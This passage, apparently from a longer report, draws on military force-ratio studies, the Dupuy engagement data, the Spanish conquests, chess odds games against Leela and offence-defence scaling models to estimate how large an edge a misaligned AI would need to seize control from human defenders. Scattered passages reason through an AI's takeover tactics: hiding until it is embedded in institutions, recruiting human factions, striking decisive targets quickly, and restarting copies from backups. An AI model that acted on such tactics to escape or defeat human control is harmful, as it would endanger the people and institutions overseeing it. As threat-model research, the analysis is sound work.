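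At break-even, the attacker is still winning in the main sectors, where its fractional losses are only about 30% of the defender's. Fractional losses are equal across the whole theatre because about 45% of the attacking force faces heavy fighting, compared with about 13% of the defending force. Whether the local victory wins the war depends on what lies behind those sectors. Davis notes that a breakthrough on too narrow a front could leave most of the defending army intact.

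Davis's other assumptions give break-even ratios from 1.2 to 2.1. The ratio is 1.2 if the attacker takes more risks, with a narrower attack and smaller reserves, and 2.1 if the defender anticipates the attack and moves some troops to meet it. Estimates of the balance in Central Europe in the 1980s ran from 1.5 to 2.2, which he thinks helps explain why the NATO debate was so hard to settle. The answer depended on how NATO would respond to warnings, which couldn't be determined by counting divisions.

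In mobile warfare, the defender may have no prepared positions and little advantage. If the two sides have equal kill rates, the 9 in the first equation becomes 1. An attacker that concentrates on 30% of the front, with a ratio of 0.83 elsewhere, can then break even while slightly outnumbered, at a theatre ratio of about 0.84. Davis assumes here that the defender holds back a larger reserve than the attacker. Under the same assumptions, Davis finds that an attacker needs a ratio of about 1.3 to keep its fractional losses to a quarter of the defender's, and about 2 to keep them to a ninth.

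These figures hold only if the battle ends before the defender can respond. As reserves and troops from quiet sectors arrive, the attacker loses the benefit of concentration and the break-even ratio rises. Moving troops between sectors may take ten times as long as committing reserves, because of distance, poor intelligence or disagreements between allied commanders. Within one sector, a single commander can shift units much faster. Davis therefore thinks a three-to-one rule could hold for both a battalion and the division it belongs to, but not for a whole theatre.

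A local ratio doesn't carry over directly to a whole war, because the conversion depends on how much of the front the attacker must win and how fast the defenders can help each other. The same is true for AI. Suppose every company and government had defences that gave it a threefold advantage in its own sector. A misaligned AI that could choose a few decisive targets and finish before help arrived might need only about 1.5 times the world's combined defensive strength, rather than three times. If the defenders could pool their efforts within hours, it would need closer to three times.

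Davis also considers the local rule approximately right only when the opponents are equally competent, one makes a frontal attack on the other's prepared positions in good terrain, and strength means a score based mainly on tanks and other major equipment. A much more capable attacker needs a lower ratio, as the United States did against Iraq in 1991. An estimate that assumes a large capability edge therefore falls outside the conditions in which the rule might hold.

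### Luck and tolerance for losses

Davis connects two different measures of break-even, equal fractional losses and even odds of winning. Citing simulations from the University of the Bundeswehr in Germany, he explains that a sector battle at three to one would probably end in a win for one side or the other rather than a stalemate, with each side having about a 50% chance. This may give the Army's claim a theoretical basis for battles where the local rule holds.

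Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, examine when those odds would really be even. They add random variation to the square law and start with 60 attackers against 20 defenders. Each side stops fighting after losing a certain fraction of its force, f_A for attackers and f_D for defenders. Before any luck is added, the battle is a draw when the defenders' effectiveness per unit, relative to the attackers', is:

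F² × [1 − (1 − f_A)²] / [1 − (1 − f_D)²]

To hold off three times their number, defenders need the usual ninefold advantage in effectiveness if both sides stop fighting at the same fraction of losses, whether 30% or 90%, because the fractions cancel. If attackers stop at 30% and defenders at 50%, the required advantage falls to 6.12 times because the defenders can bear heavier losses.

The formula also gives the force ratio attackers need. If defenders are nine times as effective and give up after losing 30% of their force, attackers who also give up at 30% need three-to-one odds, but attackers willing to lose every unit need only about 2.1 to one. This could matter for AI, since a system that can restart its copies from a backup has less reason to stop than a human army does, although losing hardware would still set it back.

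When Liang and Zhong add luck, the attacker's chance of winning starts high if the defenders' effectiveness is below the draw point and low if it is above, then drifts towards 50% as the battle continues. Defenders who tolerate more losses than the attackers keep the advantage even when their effectiveness is somewhat below the draw point. Liang and Zhong conclude that three-to-one odds favour the attacker only for some combinations of effectiveness and tolerance.

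Their probabilities likely exaggerate the role of luck. They give each soldier the casualty rate of the whole force when deriving the random term. With 60 attackers, this makes the variance of the attackers' losses about 60 times what it would be if soldiers fell one at a time at Lanchester's rate. The draw points are more useful because they don't depend on this step.

### What happened in 672 engagements

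The claim that three-to-one odds give an attacker a 50% chance of success is easy to check against the Dupuy Institute's division-level database, which covers engagements from 1904 to 1991. Of these, 672 have both a force ratio and an outcome. The institute also repeated the count without 102 engagements in which the attack was limited.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, all engagements | Number | Attacker won, limited attacks removed | Number |
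|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% | 9 | 25% | 8 |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% | 77 | 52% | 62 |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% | 150 | 62% | 133 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% | 123 | 66% | 108 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% | 56 | 80% | 49 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% | 53 | 83% | 48 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% | 48 | 70% | 40 |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% | 30 | 76% | 29 |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% | 66 | 73% | 55 |
| 6.06–7.90 | 88% | 17 | 88% | 17 |
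| 8.20–17.87 | 100% | 22 | 100% | 17 |
| 56.20–109.98 | – | – | 100% | 2 |

(The rows for all engagements add up to 653, so the published table omits 19 cases.)

The Army's claim is clearly wrong. Attackers who outnumbered the defender by a ratio of between 2.5 and 3.5 to one won about 76% of the time. Attackers had even odds at a ratio of roughly one to one, where their success rate rose from 42% to 55%.

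The rise is uneven, though. Attackers won 83% of engagements at ratios just below three, but only 69% just above. Asked about this drop, Lawrence replied that terrain, surprise, air support and human factors also affect the result, and that only a much larger database could average them out. Chance alone could explain the drop, since each of these two ranges has only about 50 engagements. But the win rate also showed no upward trend across the wider range from 2 to 5.87, where attackers won about 72% of 253 engagements. Above 6, they won 37 of 39.

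This may be partly because the ratio counts all the troops present, including many who did not fight. In some of the limited attacks, a division with a large numerical advantage sent only a battalion to probe the defences. Removing such cases makes sense in a test of what large forces can do, but it also raises the attackers' success rate. Between ratios of 0.5 and 2, the institute removed 47 engagements, and the rounded percentages imply that attackers had won at most three of them. Some attacks may have stayed limited because they began badly and the commander called them off. The full set is probably the safer guide to the chance that an attack succeeds, and the set without limited attacks to what happens when commanders press on.

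The record also comes mostly from the Second World War, under which the Dupuy Institute lists 576 of the 672 engagements. Results at similar force ratios varied widely depending on whose armies were fighting and when. In the 30 cases from the First World War and other conflicts before 1939, attackers with slightly fewer troops than the defender won two of only seven attacks (29%). After 1945, according to the institute, attackers with a similar disadvantage won 15 of 20 (75%).

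The 243 earlier battles, fought between 1600 and 1900, show even less of a pattern. Attackers with 0.5 to 0.98 times the defender's numbers won 54% of their battles. Those with 2 to 2.44 times the defender's numbers won 50%, though in only 16 battles. Nine of the 12 attackers with close to three times the defender's numbers won.

### Why commanders' choices distort the record

None of these percentages isolates the effect of numbers, because commanders attack when they expect to win. An outnumbered commander usually needs some other reason for confidence, such as surprise or better troops. The Dupuy Institute gives this as one reason outnumbered attackers did so well between 1600 and 1900.

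An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A hundred commanders are each considering an attack with a force equal to the defender's. Forty could achieve surprise and would win 70% of the time, while the other sixty would win 20%. If all of them attacked, 40% would succeed. But only the forty with surprise attack, so the recorded success rate is 70%.

If all hundred commanders had three-to-one odds, those with surprise would win 90% of the time and those without it 60%, which is good enough for everyone to attack. Tripling the force would raise the average commander's chance of winning from 40% to 72%, but the recorded win rate would rise by only two percentage points, to 72%.

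Defenders also choose whether to fight, and those facing hopeless odds may retreat or surrender before there is a battle to record. Those who stay to fight at four or five to one are likely to have strong positions or no way out, which could help explain the plateau in the table. Biddle and Long describe a similar process between states. The target of aggression must choose whether to concede or resist, so the wars that occur are not a random sample of possible wars.

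Both kinds of selection can make numbers look less important than they are. They also limit what we can infer about AI from the record. A misaligned AI that could choose when to attack would resemble the commanders who attacked with surprise, and might succeed without much numerical strength. But the historical success rate of attacks that commanders chose to make would not apply to every fight the AI needed to win, because to keep control it would also have to survive counterattacks at times and places that people chose.

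### Do greater numbers predict victory?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known case against judging armies by numbers in his 2004 book *Military Power*. He sorted theories of victory into those based on numbers, on technology, and on force employment, meaning how well an army uses what it has. The Dupuy Institute reports that he found no solid empirical proof for any of the three. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010), material resources predict the winner of a battle no better than a coin toss.

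Measures of military strength do not predict the outcomes of whole wars much better than those of battles. Ludvík's *The Poverty of Statistics* looked at nine conflicts between great powers over about 160 years. The side with higher military spending before the war won six, and the side with the larger peacetime army won only four. Someone tossing a coin would get at least six out of nine right about a quarter of the time, so even the first result is weak evidence that spending predicts victory.

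The Dupuy Institute's table of 653 engagements shows why troop numbers can predict winners poorly in these tests and still matter. Always betting on the attacker would have been right 63% of the time, and always betting on the larger force only 66%. But more than half of the engagements had ratios between 0.5 and 2, so a single score for the whole table mostly measures how well numbers predict the winner when neither side has an overwhelming advantage. That score obscures the results at the highest ratios, where attackers with more than eight times the defender's numbers never lost.

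Yigit's *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (2000) supports this reading with another set of records, covering 660 battles fought between 1600 and 1982. Yigit analysed 552 of them by campaign. The attacker's chance of winning generally rose with the force ratio. He considers the ratio a useful rough measure for planning a campaign, but less reliable for forecasting the result of a single battle.

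Even "winning" is hard to define. Biddle and Long give the example of St. Vith in 1944, where German troops eventually overran the American defenders, but the delay helped the Allies, so both sides achieved something. The database that Yigit used names a winner for each battle without clear criteria, so Biddle and Long instead measured how many enemy soldiers an army killed for each of its own that it lost. With that measure, they traced much of the apparent success of democracies in battle to education and skill, good relations between civilian and military leaders, and Western culture. An estimate for AI has the same problem, because a system could win most of its engagements without gaining lasting control, or gain control despite losing most of them.

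### Combat power and circular reasoning

If troop numbers predict so little, one response is to measure strength better, as Trevor Dupuy tried to do. He calculated combat power by adding up lethality scores for each side's weapons, then adjusting the total for terrain, posture, surprise and other circumstances. One of his general principles was that the side with superior combat power always wins, even if its army is smaller. After the adjustments, the break-even ratio of combat power is one to one.

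The difficulty lies in the last adjustment, a "combat effectiveness value" that Dupuy used to represent leadership, training, morale and other human qualities that nobody could count. He estimated it by comparing the actual results of battles with the results that the rest of his formula predicted. If two armies have equal strength on paper and the attacker wins easily, an analyst might infer that the attacker's troops are 1.5 times as effective, which gives the attacker 1.5 times the combat power. The finding that superior combat power won is then true by construction, because any victory by the weaker side would have led the analyst to give that side a higher value.

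The reasoning stops being circular if the analyst keeps the value of 1.5 and applies it to the next battle. If the same army attacks with 0.8 times the enemy's strength, its combat power is 1.2 times the enemy's, and it should win. With 0.6 times the strength, its combat power is 0.9 times the enemy's, and it should lose. If it won anyway, that would count against the estimate. Dupuy's principle can therefore be tested, but only on battles that the analyst did not use to set the values.

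Schwartz (1990), in *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, instead treated "superior combat power wins" as a hypothesis that evidence from 260 battles between 1937 and 1982 could refute. He considered measuring combat power by the ratios of troops, artillery pieces and tanks, which an analyst can count without knowing who won. But these ratios leave out the human qualities that Dupuy wanted to capture.

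James Taylor, a specialist in Lanchester models at the US Naval Postgraduate School, defended Dupuy's method as scientifically sound in an article that the Dupuy Institute reprinted. He acknowledged that Dupuy's weapon scores were arbitrary, as Dupuy realised, but argued that they were useful if applied consistently. He also warned against using a single curve or score outside the method, because each part depends on the others. Taylor explained that Dupuy had to rely on military judgement where historical records were incomplete or inconsistent, as they often are. Knowledge of a battle's outcome could therefore influence the inputs, even unintentionally.

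If an army has fought several times, analysts can use the later battles to check their estimate of its effectiveness. A misaligned AI would have no earlier takeover attempts to study, so analysts would have to estimate its effectiveness from exercises, cyber tests or smaller conflicts, and assume that the estimate would hold in a fight with everyone who resists the AI.

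## How far skill and technology have made up for small numbers

Trevor Dupuy's estimates of combat effectiveness give a rough idea of how much modern armies have differed, soldier for soldier. In *A Genius for War* (1977), he calculated that German ground troops in the Second World War inflicted casualties on the British and Americans at about a 50% higher rate than they suffered them. After allowing for terrain, posture and weapons, he estimated that 100 Germans were as effective as about 120 of their opponents. He also estimated that Israeli forces were about twice as effective as Egyptian forces in 1973.

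Under Dupuy's method, an army with a value of two can match an enemy twice its size, whereas the square law would require four times the enemy's kill rate. Gaps of 20%, or even two to one, are small compared with the ninefold advantage in weapons that RAND treats as a practical limit. The gaps probably stayed small because rivals who fight for years buy similar weapons and copy each other's methods. Defenders might not have time to do that against an AI that won quickly.

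### The Gulf War

In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of several hundred thousand and lost about 240 soldiers, according to Stephen Biddle's article *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, and less than a twentieth of the German rate in the invasions of Poland and France.

Biddle doubted that American technology alone could explain the result, although many observers credited it. One reason was that Marine units with an older model of tank also lost very few soldiers. He studied the Battle of 73 Easting, where American armoured cavalry ran into Iraq's Republican Guard during a sandstorm. The Americans could see through the sand with thermal sights. The Iraqis had piled loose sand in front of their vehicles instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without stopping a tank round, and their outposts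 gave no useful warning. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose steeply if either the Iraqis avoided these mistakes or the Americans lacked their advanced equipment.

Biddle concluded that better equipment and the enemy's mistakes multiplied each other's effects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose better equipment alone would triple the number of enemy vehicles destroyed per vehicle lost, and the enemy's mistakes alone would also triple it. Together they would increase it ninefold, but against a careful enemy the same equipment would only triple it. Similarly, an AI's edge measured against badly prepared defenders would overstate its edge against good ones. Defenders could shrink that edge by making fewer basic errors, without becoming more intelligent.

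The coalition was also a very large force. Its victory shows how few casualties a side with better weapons and training can suffer, but we can't infer from it how small a force could have won.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the early sixteenth century, small forces took over much larger societies. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argues from three of these cases that a small AI might take over the world without being vastly more capable than its opponents. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

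Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and then had to fight his way out of the city with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

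Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him, and ruled through him and later through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. The Spanish didn't complete their control until 1572.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannon than he did.

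Kokotajlo thinks technology mattered in all three cases but wasn't overwhelming. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he adds that Spanish firearms took two minutes to reload, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, and suggests they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the conquerors had gained from experience. Pizarro, for example, could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast.

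Calling the technological edge modest is debatable, since the Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or gunpowder. The sample is also small. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He doesn't count these as failed conquests, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell.

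### Disease and native allies

Historians give more weight to conditions that the Spaniards didn't create. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, credits smallpox as much as arms and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán. Another Macmillan textbook says historians combine several explanations, including the conquistadors' boldness and military superiority. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) names disease, native disunity and steel weapons as the main causes, and argues that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. If he is right, the causes of the conquests multiplied each other's effects, much as the causes Biddle identified did in Iraq.

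Smallpox helped the Spaniards more through the disorder it caused than by improving their force ratio, since it killed Cortés's allies too. It killed the emperor Cuitláhuac within months after he drove the Spaniards out of the capital. An epidemic also probably killed the Inca ruler whose sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

Readers pressed Kokotajlo on this point, and for a time he limited his claim to periods of "chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war among his enemies. But Afonso had more support from home and wanted only ports, so his case doesn't show that a small force could have taken a whole empire in normal times.

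Native allies matter even more for an estimate of the edge. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the 1,000 Spaniards faced at least 80 times their number. By the square law, without allies each Spaniard would have had to kill at least 6,400 times as fast as an Aztec warrior to break even, which no account of the fighting supports. But most of Cortés's army had been recruited in Mexico, and counting those allies, the ratio of forces was somewhere between almost four to one against him and two and a half to one in his favour.

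A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, raised this objection, noting that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI would have such help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. In his talk, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to beat everyone at once.

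A force that recruits from those it defeats needs an edge large enough to keep it growing. Beyond that point, a larger population to conquer just means more victories. Suppose a force of 500 fights groups of its own size, one at a time. In each victory it loses 20% of its soldiers and recruits 40% of the number it fought, so it grows by a fifth. Thirty victories turn 500 soldiers into more than 100,000. If it recruits only 10%, it shrinks by a tenth each time and soon disappears. When one participant in the discussion of the talk tried to express the Spanish advantage as a single multiplier, another suggested that, once an advantage passes some threshold, the extent of a conquest may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

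But the growth depends on finding people willing to join. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been at war with the Aztecs long before he arrived. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Cortés had and could therefore steer human institutions as it wished. Foresight would help it find and exploit divisions, but the number of divisions depends on the defenders. An attacker may also fail to control the allies it recruits. For years after the conquest, the Spaniards governed mostly through local elites and existing systems of tribute, so a better-organised revolt might still have removed them.

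### Chess with missing pieces

These conquests are too few and too different from one another to show how many soldiers a given advantage in skill can replace. The similar trade-off between skill and material can be measured in chess, because players have skill ratings and their pieces can be counted. Players can remove pieces from the stronger side, which is called giving odds, and see when the game becomes even.

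The usual measure of skill is the Elo rating. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of 91%. Masters are rated about 2200 and leading grandmasters above 2700.

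In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes his games against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549. He estimated his own rating at about 1100, which gives him one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game. Starting without its queen, Stockfish beat him only once in ten games. Without its two bishops, it won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about twenty in a row before he got a draw, and he needed about thirty more games to win one. Without a knight, it beat him every time.

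He won by avoiding gross blunders and exchanging pieces whenever he could. Equal losses favour the side with more, as they do in Lanchester's equations. By the usual count, a side without its queen has 30 points of material against 39. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 18 to 27, and the larger side's advantage has grown from 30% to 50%. His opponent's missing rook helped him much less than he expected because a rook starts in the corner and usually enters the game late. Until he could use his extra rook, he had roughly equal forces against a far stronger opponent. Defenders whose reserves can't reach the fight have the same problem.

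titotal concludes that some resource imbalance will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. He was arguing against the claim that people facing a superior AI must lose just as an amateur loses to a grandmaster, and for that purpose one counterexample is enough. His numbers are much less secure than his conclusion.

### Engines built to play from behind

Stockfish searches for the move that works best against an opponent who replies perfectly. Without a queen, almost any move loses against perfect replies, so the engine's search does little to favor a risky trap that an amateur would fall into. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by setting traps suited to a weak player.

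*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) measured how much a chess engine playing without its queen gains when its search allows for the opponent's mistakes. It used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine with versions trained for odds games. With its ordinary search, Leela without a queen won 23% of its games against a fixed opponent when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800 positions, and only 25% at 20,000. More computation eventually lowered the win rate because the search assumed replies the opponent would never find. Joshi's version stops refining its forecast of the opponent's replies after a few visits to a position, so the forecast still includes mistakes, but it continues to search Leela's own moves in depth. It won 37%, 58% and 82% of its games at the same three settings. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 rating points to Leela's odds versions against people online.

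Extra computing power therefore helped the engine consistently only when it had a realistic model of its opponent. The same could be true of an AI facing people, and an AI trained on human writing would have far more information for building such a model than Stockfish had.

Leela's odds versions have since beaten some of the best players in the world, especially in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, reported several matches on a chess forum. His post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 in blitz to Leela without a knight and 9.5–4.5 to Leela without a rook, and drew a match against Leela without a queen at an even faster pace. Another of his posts, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, reports that the grandmaster Alexei Sarana lost 12.5–0.5 to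 Leela without a knight, while Levy Rozman, an International Master (the title below grandmaster), won 3–2 against Leela without a queen.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered a prize for beating a version of Leela that starts without its queen while the human starts without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine International Masters tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead, 20 points to 14.

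People do better against Leela when they have more time. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin, a grandmaster, led 4–3 at knight odds with one game left. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem played Leela, which started without a rook. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money as an incentive. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Against titled players it won 9, drew 5 and lost 3, even though it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Every player who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%.

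Online records probably make the engine look somewhat stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players move on to a harder handicap once they start winning regularly, and that many copy Leela's fast pace and blunder. Leela also cannot overcome every handicap. One person who had played about 15 ordinary games in his life beat it within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights.

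The better engine reverses titotal's result. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player would need a rating of about 2400, near International Master level, to break even against its engine at queen odds in blitz. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1100 would score less than 0.1% against it, whereas titotal scored about 90% against Stockfish. Stockfish was already superhuman at ordinary chess, so the difference comes almost entirely from training and search designed for playing at odds.

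### What a pawn is worth

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted the result of this kind of game using a rule of thumb, credited to Kaufman, that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. By that rule, losing the queen should reduce AlphaZero, an engine rated about 3500, to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should crush it. But Kaufman, as quoted in Chess for All Ages (2013), was describing a narrower case, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent blunders a single pawn in the middle of a game.

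Results from Leela Chess Zero allow a rough check. They provide the break-even ratings and the values of the handicaps in pawns. The last column is the difference between 3500 and the break-even rating, divided by the handicap in pawns. This assumes that Leela with all its pieces would also be rated 3500.

| Handicap and pace | Value in pawns | Break-even rating | Rating points per pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
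| Knight, classical | 3 | 2600 | 300 |
| Rook, classical | 4 | 2400 | 275 |
| Rook, blitz | 4 | 2909 | about 150 |
| Queen, blitz | 8 | about 2400 | about 140 |

So 200 points per pawn is a reasonable middle value, but it is too low for slow games and too high for fast ones. The forum's prediction for a missing queen is wrong by about 900 points in blitz, though it may be accurate in slow games. Kaufman finds that at rook odds, players perform about 600 points better against Leela in classical games than in blitz. If the difference is the same at queen odds, Leela would play at about 1800 in classical games, and a 2500 grandmaster would score 98% against it.

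The value of extra material also depends on the skill of the player who has it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near International Master strength, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces so often that starting a knight ahead hardly matters. If this carries over to conflict, a large stock of weapons or computers protects defenders only to the extent that they can use it well.

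### What chess leaves out

In chess, both players know from the first move that they are opponents. titotal imagined people discovering a rogue AI early, while they still had most of the resources. A commenter on his post replied that a hostile AI would not reveal itself at its weakest moment. If it waited until it was working inside the defenders' institutions, the balance of resources at the start of the conflict could be very different from what people expected.

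Cortés gained nearly all his army by persuading people to join him, but chess pieces can't change sides, and a player can't invent a new piece during a game. titotal accepts that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. He also points out that the AI's disadvantage in resources could be far greater than starting without a queen, since an AI caught early might face the world's armies while relying on people for electricity and servers.

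Other differences would hurt the AI. A chess engine knows the rules completely and can calculate the result of any sequence of moves without playing it. An AI designing a weapon would have to learn how materials and machines behave. The forum post makes this argument about fusion power. It expects that even a superintelligent designer would need imperfect simulations followed by experiments, which take time and equipment and could expose the AI. Leela's developers could also improve it after watching it lose, and by December 2025 people had played more than a million games against its odds versions. An AI whose first takeover attempt failed might not get a second.

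### Why the exchange rate varies

Skill can make up for a larger disadvantage in some contests than in others. In noughts and crosses, any careful child can draw against the best possible opponent, so greater intelligence gives no advantage. In chess, the engine Leela can start a rook down against a strong player and still win as often as it loses. Open conflict has many more possible moves than chess, which may leave more room for skill, but physical limits can remove that room, as when a data centre loses its power supply and a cleverer plan doesn't help.

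More time to think also helped the human players. It accounts for the 600-point gap between blitz and classical chess, since the engine's handicap was the same in both. Defenders who could slow a conflict down, for instance by disconnecting systems until they had checked them, might gain more from the added time than from extra equipment. An AI would therefore have a reason to force quick decisions.

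The rate also depends on what each side needs from the contest. Players in the 2026 challenge found it fairly easy to get a draw, because Leela usually allowed a repeated position when it was far behind, but a draw didn't help them win the prize. For people resisting an AI, a stalemate that left them in control of their own institutions would count as success, so an AI could need a much larger edge to gain lasting control than to avoid defeat.

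## The balance between attack and defence, and how it changes with scale

In chess, the handicap that skill could overcome depended on the time limit and on what counted as success. Scholars of international security study a similar variation in war using the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending for a given objective, form of conflict and pair of opponents. A country may be able to hold a mountain pass cheaply but have to spend heavily to protect its coast against the same enemy. The balance can also shift as both sides grow, so an edge that is enough for an AI when each side has a thousand drones might not be enough when each has a million.

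### From a fixed ratio to a function

Analysts usually express the balance as a ratio of spending. In an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, an attacker who must invest $3 million to beat a defender who invests $1 million faces a balance of 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out two hidden assumptions in this definition. The first is that only the ratio matters, so $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. The second is that an attack either succeeds or fails completely, although an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure may partly succeed.

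They replace the ratio with a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests:

expected success = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, in money, troops or some other unit. Success can be a probability of victory, an area of land, or anything else the attacker wants.

Economists often use a version named after Gordon Tullock. Cunningham, in notes on how AI might change the balance, writes it with a term for each side's effectiveness. If numbers count in the same way for both sides, the attacker's chance of winning is:

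P = aA^r / (aA^r + dD^r)

Here *a* and *d* are the effectiveness of one unit on each side, and *r* sets how much numbers matter. With r = 2, the attacker's odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' fighting strengths under Lanchester's square law. With r = 1 and defenders who are twice as effective, an attacker must outnumber them 2:1 for even odds and 18:1 for a 90% chance of winning. Raising the chance from 50% to 90% multiplies the required ratio by nine, while the defenders' advantage only doubles it.

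In this formula, doubling both forces doesn't change the odds, but it does if the two sides have different exponents. Suppose the two sides are equally effective, with an exponent of 1 for attackers and 2 for defenders. They have even odds with one unit each, but the attacker's chance of winning falls to 9% with ten units each.

Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures that can capture such changes. *Ratio-for-success* starts from a fixed goal S* and compares the defender's investment with the smallest attacking investment that achieves it:

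R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A higher value means an easier attack. *Success-from-a-ratio* instead fixes the ratio between the two investments and gives the attacker's expected success at each level of D. Both measures depend on D, so they can rise or fall as the conflict grows.

### A front with ten points of attack

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply these measures to a simple model of an invasion. A front has N points where the attacker might strike. The defenders don't know which points the attacker will choose, so they spread their forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but can fit at most M units at each, because crowded troops get in each other's way and are easy targets for artillery. To break through at a point, the attacker needs B times the local defending force. It loses B units for each defending unit there, and the rest get through.

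Suppose a defender spreads its force evenly over ten points, each unit of defenders can stop two units of attackers (a local requirement of 2:1), and the attacker can send at most one unit to each point. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the defender has 0.2 at every point. The attacker strikes two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through in total. With four units each, the attacker strikes four points but gets only 0.2 through at each, or 0.8 in total. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is just enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

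The same formula gives the number of attackers needed to get one unit through:

| Defending units | Units through, equal forces | Attackers needed to get one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

An attacker facing two or three defending units can reach its goal with a slightly smaller force than the defender's, although it needs two-to-one odds wherever it fights. Against five defending units, no number of attackers is enough.

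Attack gains first because a small defending force is spread thinly, and a larger attacking force can exploit more of the weak points at once. Defence gains later because the front is finite, and once the defenders hold every point strongly enough, the attacker has no weak points left to concentrate on. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling, and also find it in a model of the search for software flaws.

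Attack gains early on only if we measure success by the number of attacking units that get through. The share that gets through falls from the start, from 80% when each side has one unit to 60% with two and 20% with four. Early increases in investment on both sides therefore help an attacker who needs a force of a certain size behind the lines, but never one who needs to keep a certain share of its army. A misaligned AI might be the first kind of attacker if a few intruders could copy themselves or seize something decisive.

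The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 fit the model's logic. The Allies deceived the Germans into guarding many possible landing sites, then concentrated their own forces on five beaches. One beach was so congested that more troops might not have helped. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the Germans could have defended every plausible site if both sides had had far larger forces. They also suggest that if both forces had been far smaller, the Allies might have broken through but been too weak to achieve anything afterwards.

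### When more defence is not enough

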